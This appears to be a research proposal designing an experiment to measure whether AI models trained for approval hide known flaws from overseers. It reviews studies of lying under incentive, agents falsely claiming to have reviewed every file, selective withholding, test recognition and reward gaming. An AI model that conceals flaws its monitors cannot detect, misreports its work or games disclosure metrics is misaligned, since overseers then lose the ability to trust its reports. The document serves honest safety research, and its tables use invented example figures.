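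The idea goes back to Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained models to answer questions, judge whether an answer had flaws, and write critiques. They compared two ways of choosing the better of two answers. One used the model's own judgment of which answer was less likely to be flawed, and the other used the severity of the flaws in its written critiques. For summaries and a type of logic problem, the model's judgment worked better, which suggests it had relevant knowledge that it didn't put into its critiques. For addition and a reading test, the critiques worked better.

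These models learned by imitating critiques that people wrote, and nobody rewarded them for winning approval. A model can therefore leave a flaw unmentioned without any incentive to hide it, so the no-stakes review should ask for a written list instead of asking about each flaw in turn.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, made a similar comparison for lies. They gave models a reason to misstate a fact, then asked about the same fact three times in a neutral way. If the neutral answers were inconsistent, they treated the model as having no belief to contradict. Models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest in stating them (−0.60). However, the benchmark deliberately excludes omissions, which are the main concern here.

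The review needs a fresh conversation because models go easier on work that appears as their own earlier output. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models rate code. The models rated working code above faulty code 99% of the time in a new conversation, but 89% of the time when they wrote and rated the code in the same response. Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. A proposer that reviewed its plan right after writing it would probably overlook more flaws, and researchers would then mistake some flaws it had hidden for flaws it didn't know about.

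Even a fresh review can't show what the model had in mind while writing. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu et al., 2026) warns that a later answer may reflect a revised judgment. For example, the model might first think of the rollback during the review. To guard against this, a second version of the test could include a memo that states every flaw. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu et al., 2026) separates deception from inability this way, giving models the relevant facts in both a neutral version of each task and one with an added reason to deceive. A model might treat a flaw stated in the memo differently from one it found itself, so the experiment should run the test both with and without the memo.

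The proposer could also hide flaws during the review. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves a general version of this problem for claims about the ability to tell two things apart. A test can expose a model that falsely claims this ability, but no behavioral test can expose one that has it and consistently acts as if it doesn't.

A partial remedy is to have the model review the same plans before it is trained. If it reports the rollback problem then but not after training, training has either taught it to conceal the problem or made it worse at noticing it. Wei and colleagues found that their prosecutors became worse at recognizing fabricated claims, so the second explanation is possible.

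The starting model's list also makes the arms easier to compare. Training with a critic might teach a model to find subtler flaws, so its list of known flaws would include some that are harder to explain. The main analysis should therefore count only flaws that both the starting model and the trained model find, and report how many each arm loses.

### Severity-weighted disclosure and the exposure gap

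The first measure is the share of known harm that the weaknesses section covers:

severity-weighted disclosure = Σ wᵢdᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the severity of known flaw i, and dᵢ ranges from 0 if the section omits the flaw to 1 if the section states it clearly.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, used the same kind of formula for the opposite purpose. They trained models to negotiate for a client without revealing secrets such as the client's budget. A second model, which didn't know the secrets, read each reply and tried to reconstruct them. A judge scored how much of each secret the second model had recovered as 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1.

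This method would suit admissions because it measures what a reader can learn from the text. A reader who hasn't seen the list of flaws would read the weaknesses section and write down what could go wrong with the plan. In the hospital example, a section that mentions only the delay and the training costs scores 29%. Adding "some records may be affected" might earn 0.33 of the credit for the rollback problem, which would raise the total to about 52%.

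Huang and colleagues' training also shows that models can learn to withhold information selectively. It reduced leakage by 31 to 44 percentage points in models with eight billion parameters, which also got better at the negotiation task. But the reward penalized leakage directly, so the result doesn't show that a reward for approval would have the same effect.

The second measure, the exposure gap, is the disclosure rate for flaws the critic can find minus the rate for equally severe flaws it can't. It would be better to control what the critic can read than to sort flaws by how often a trained critic finds them, because the flaws it misses might also be harder to describe. Suppose the critic and the judge always see the main plan but never the technical appendix, while the proposer sees both. Researchers can then make two copies of these documents, with the evidence for a flaw in the main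 plan of one and the appendix of the other, so that the critic can find the same flaw only in the first copy.

The proposer would have to learn from its scores that nobody checks the appendix. In the approval-only arm, researchers sort the flaws in the same way, although there is no critic. The results might look like this:

| Training | Findable flaws disclosed | Hidden flaws disclosed | Exposure gap |
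|---|---|---|---|
| Approval with a critic | 72% | 31% | 41 points |
| Approval only | 50% | 47% | 3 points |

The gaps differ by 38 points. Subtracting the approval-only gap removes influences that both arms share, such as flaws in the main plan being easier to notice or the judge spotting some of them unaided.

If half the flaws are findable, the average disclosure rate is 51.5% with a critic and 48.5% without one. The exposure gap would show that the proposer's admissions depended heavily on which flaws the critic could find, whereas the averages alone would suggest only that the critic had made the proposer slightly more candid.

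Researchers should always report both disclosure rates, because the gap alone can mislead. A proposer that admits nothing, for example, would have a gap of zero. If the critic arm had disclosed 72% of findable flaws and 47% of hidden ones, the gap would still be 25 points, but the critic would have increased candor about some flaws without reducing it for the others. In the table, disclosure of hidden flaws instead falls from 47% to 31%, which is more worrying.

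### The framing premium and judge error

Severity-weighted disclosure can't detect favorable framing, since a section that plays down the rollback problem can still score 100%.

The third measure, the framing premium, is the approval rate for the model's own wording minus the rate for a neutral restatement of the same facts. Someone who doesn't know which arm a section came from restates the section in plain language, with the most serious flaw first. Different copies of the judge then read the same plan with either the original section or the restatement. If 64% approve the plan with the model's wording and 52% approve it with the restatement, the premium is 12 percentage points.

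Researchers should measure this premium with the judge used in training and with judges the proposer never trained against. A premium that appears only with the training judge would suggest that the proposer has learned what that particular judge tends to approve. A positive premium can also arise without manipulation. The proposer might explain a flaw more clearly than the restatement does, and the judge might approve the plan because the clearer explanation shows that the flaw is manageable.

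The fourth measure, judge error, helps to tell these cases apart. A panel of experts who know all the flaws first agrees on what the plan is worth, say 60 points out of 100. Some copies of the judge estimate the plan's worth without the weaknesses section, and others estimate it with the section. The admission's effect is

reduction in judge error = |estimate without the section − true value| − |estimate with the section − true value|

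Suppose the judge gives the plan 80 points without the section, an error of 20. After reading a candid section, the judge gives it 63, so the error falls by 17. After reading a section that admits only the delay and the training costs, the judge trusts the author more and gives the plan 86, so the error rises by 6. A section that listed forty trivial defects might lower the estimate to 35, which would also increase the error.

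The researchers should tell the judge that they removed the section. Otherwise, it might mark the plan down as if the proposer had left the section out.

Liang and colleagues provide a precedent for measuring the effect of a text instead of asking whether it seems misleading. In simulated shopping tasks, they estimated how much each misleading tactic reduced the value of users' choices. Paltering reduced it by 0.49 on their scale before RLHF and by 0.89 afterward, while the harm from unverified claims stayed about the same. People asked to label the tactics often disagreed, with agreement scores between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An experiment that relied on people's impressions of candor would probably have the same problem.

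### What each view predicts

The table compares what the three views predict for training with a critic and for training on approval alone, except where it refers to all arms.

| Measure | Rivalry makes admissions self-serving | Rivalry forces candor or better proposals | Admissions depend on details the reward leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity-weighted disclosure | At most a modest rise with a critic, because serious hidden flaws stay out | A clear rise with a critic, or fewer flaws left in revised plans | Similar averages in all arms, with large differences between runs |
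| Exposure gap | Large with a critic, small without one | Small with a critic, with high disclosure of both kinds of flaw | Near zero on average, with runs on both sides |
| Framing premium | Positive, and at least as large with a critic | Close to zero with a critic, and smaller than without one | No consistent direction |
| Judge error | Admissions don't reduce it, or they increase it | Admissions reduce it | Admissions reduce it in some runs and increase it in others |

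The invented exposure gaps fit the self-serving view. The invented framing premium doesn't support any view yet, because it hasn't been compared between the arms with and without a critic. If the premium were 12 points in both, it would come from approval training in general rather than from rivalry.

A weaker form of the candor view also predicts an exposure gap. If a critic's only effect is to make the proposer admit flaws the critic can find, disclosure will rise only for those flaws. The stronger form relies on a skeptical judge who treats silence as evidence of a flaw, so it predicts that the proposer will also disclose more of the flaws the critic can't find.

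A follow-up could test more directly whether training selects admissions for their effect on approval. Researchers could let the critic read the appendix but not the main plan, then continue training. If the proposer starts admitting the appendix's flaws and stops admitting the main plan's, its admissions depend on what the critic can read. A proposer that discloses flaws according to their severity should admit mostly the same flaws as before.

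The correctness arm is the baseline for the third view. Its reward doesn't depend on the critic or on how admissions are worded, so any exposure gap or framing premium there has another cause. If results in the other arms have the same average and spread, the judge probably put little pressure on admissions.

More than one view could be right, depending on the flaw, so researchers should also report the results separately for severe and minor flaws.

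### Why the number of training runs matters

Models trained in the same way can differ widely in what they admit, so the experiment has to compare training runs, not individual plans. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.20, close to the figure in Feng and colleagues' main experiment, the standard error of a difference between two arms is

0.20 × √(2/n)

where n is the number of runs in each arm. This is about 0.13 with 5 runs per arm and 0.06 with 20.

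The invented 38-point difference between exposure gaps would be three standard errors with 5 runs per arm and six with 20. A 12-point difference in framing premium would be less than one standard error with 5 runs per arm and about two with 20. Researchers would need about 44 runs per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that 12-point difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Testing each model on more plans doesn't make up for training only a few models. Suppose researchers train 5 models per arm and test each on 400 plans. If they treat the 2,000 results per arm as independent, they will calculate a standard error of about 0.016, an eighth of the correct one. They could then easily mistake a chance difference between the two sets of models for an effect of the critic.

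The 0.20 is also a guess for the exposure gap, which is the difference between two disclosure rates in the same model. If each rate varied independently by 0.20, the gap would vary by about 0.28, and the standard error with 5 runs would be 0.18. If the two rates tended to rise and fall together, the gap would vary less. A pilot study with a small model could measure how much the gap varies before the full experiment.

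### What existing benchmarks could supply

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) provides the closest existing materials for this measurement. Each of its 160 scenarios contains three favorable and three unfavorable facts about a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. A model summarizes the facts twice, once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution with a goal such as increasing sales. Because both summaries draw on the same facts, any difference between them comes from which facts the model selects or how it presents them.

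The institutional goal hardly changed which facts the twelve model configurations included. The largest average shift toward favorable facts was 0.03, on a scale where omitting one unfavorable fact counts as 0.33. The wording changed more, by 0.15 to 0.30 on a scale where each mention of a fact scores −1, 0 or 1. Favorable facts also tended to come earlier.

This suggests favorable framing may be easier to produce than strategic omission. But the models had only six short facts to summarize, so a missing fact would have been conspicuous. Leaving one technical problem out of a long migration plan would be much less noticeable. The models' goal also came from a prompt instead of from training. JANUS scores the wording itself, so researchers would have to add a judge to find out whether the wording wins approval, along with severity ratings and a critic.

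For longer tasks, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) offers five file-review scenarios with planted defects. The researchers asked agents to review every file and checked each agent's action log to see whether it had. The agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the skipped files.

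These agents were reporting on their own work, not on the weaknesses of a plan, but a record of which files the proposer opened would still strengthen the test for known flaws. If the proposer never opened the appendix, it may not have known about the rollback problem when it wrote the plan, even if it found the problem in a later review.

Xu and colleagues' 1,532 pairs of tasks cover 28 professional fields and could supply realistic settings. Their AI judge agreed with the majority of human raters on 97 of 100 sampled cases, but the disagreements mostly concerned implicit concealment, which the proposed experiment needs to judge correctly. Scoring each flaw against a list would therefore be safer than asking a judge whether the whole section is deceptive.

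Researchers could produce more planted flaws by adapting the method in *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which automatically inserts contradictions into scientific papers and controls their type and severity. But a contradiction is visible in the text, whereas the hospital's rollback problem might be a missing safeguard. Some kinds of omission have no benchmark. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a survey of deception tests, gives the example of a model that conceals the source of its information because revealing it would make the model less persuasive.

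### Planted flaws that look planted

A proposer might admit a planted flaw simply because it stands out. Litvak (2026) had this problem in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* when planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first errors were so obvious that AI models caught almost all of them. Litvak made the errors subtler by deleting text as well as altering it, for example by removing the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure. The best system then caught 71 of the errors and the worst 30.

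Flaws can also be too subtle for the proposer to find, which makes them useless for measuring candor. Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they all missed were deletions. The useful flaws are those the proposer finds and the critic misses. Litvak's results suggest that different models miss different errors, so such flaws should exist even without restricting what the critic can read.

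Before running their agents, Smyth and colleagues confirmed that a model reported each defect when it reviewed only the relevant files, and that it stopped reporting the defect once they removed it. The same checks would help here. Researchers could also mix planted flaws with flaws from real projects and ask experts to guess which are which. If the experts do much better than chance, the planted flaws need to be more realistic.

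*Auditing AI peer reviewers* warns that a blatant error might draw attention away from a subtle one in the same paper. Each flaw should therefore appear in several combinations with others, and sometimes by itself.

### Proposers that recognize a test

A model that detects it is being tested might disclose more than it normally would. Ren and colleagues advise against placeholder names such as "ABC Company" because they can make a prompt look like a test. Realistic documents would reduce this risk but wouldn't remove it.

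Researchers could also score the weaknesses sections that the proposer wrote near the end of training, when those sections still affected its reward. If they listed far fewer hidden flaws than the sections from the later test, the test results wouldn't be a reliable guide to the proposer's usual behavior. The comparison would be fair only if the plans were equally difficult.

A proposer might also notice that the no-stakes review differs from its training tasks and list problems more freely. That would help, because the review is meant to bring out every problem the model can find. It would be a problem if the proposer treated the review as another bid for approval and left out the same flaws again.

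### Biased restatements and shared blind spots

The framing premium depends on how the neutral restatement is worded. If the writer makes every admission sound harsh, even a candid proposer will seem to gain from its own wording. Several people should write the restatements independently, and a separate reader should check that both versions convey the same facts. *Framing Matters* (2026) uses similar safeguards when it rewords options in a decision, screening each version for quality and prohibiting new facts.

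The researchers should also restate some admissions that people have already written plainly. The framing premium for these should be zero. If it is 5 points, the restating itself is probably lowering approval, and the 12-point premium in the invented example should be reduced to about 7.

Framing may have only a small effect on how often people accept honest admissions, so researchers shouldn't count on a large one. In a human test with 2,400 judgments, *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) found that framing affected how often people accepted false claims (p = 0.038) but had no reliable effect for true claims (p = 0.23), which include honest admissions. The difference between these results may be due to chance.

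An AI judge from the same model family as the proposer may share its blind spots. It might underrate the rollback problem for the same reasons, and would then rate a misleading weaknesses section as informative. The plan's true value should therefore come from the list of planted flaws and a human panel, not from a stronger AI model. It would also help to use judges from several model families and have each write its own list of risks before reading the weaknesses section.

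The experiment deliberately excludes flaws that the proposer can't find, and changing the judge wouldn't fix this. Even a proposer with a perfect disclosure score might have missed the most dangerous flaw in its plan.

### When the measures become targets

Developers who saw these results might start rewarding severity-weighted disclosure. A proposer could then score 100% by listing every defect it could think of, including ones the plan doesn't have. To catch this, the test should include plans without planted flaws and count false admissions. Judge error would also reveal the problem if the long list made the judge underrate good plans.

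Barak and colleagues reward confessions separately. Rewarding admissions separately from the plan would likewise remove the penalty for revealing a serious flaw, but a proposer could still learn which kinds of flaw the reward covers. Xiao and colleagues warn similarly about training a model against the reasoning traces that developers use to test its honesty.

Developers should therefore not use the same planted flaws, restatements and outside judges for both training and testing. They could reward disclosure of one kind of flaw, such as budget errors, and test the proposer on another, such as missing safeguards. If disclosure improves only for budget errors, the proposer has learned which flaws the reward covers, and its weaknesses sections may still leave out the rollback.
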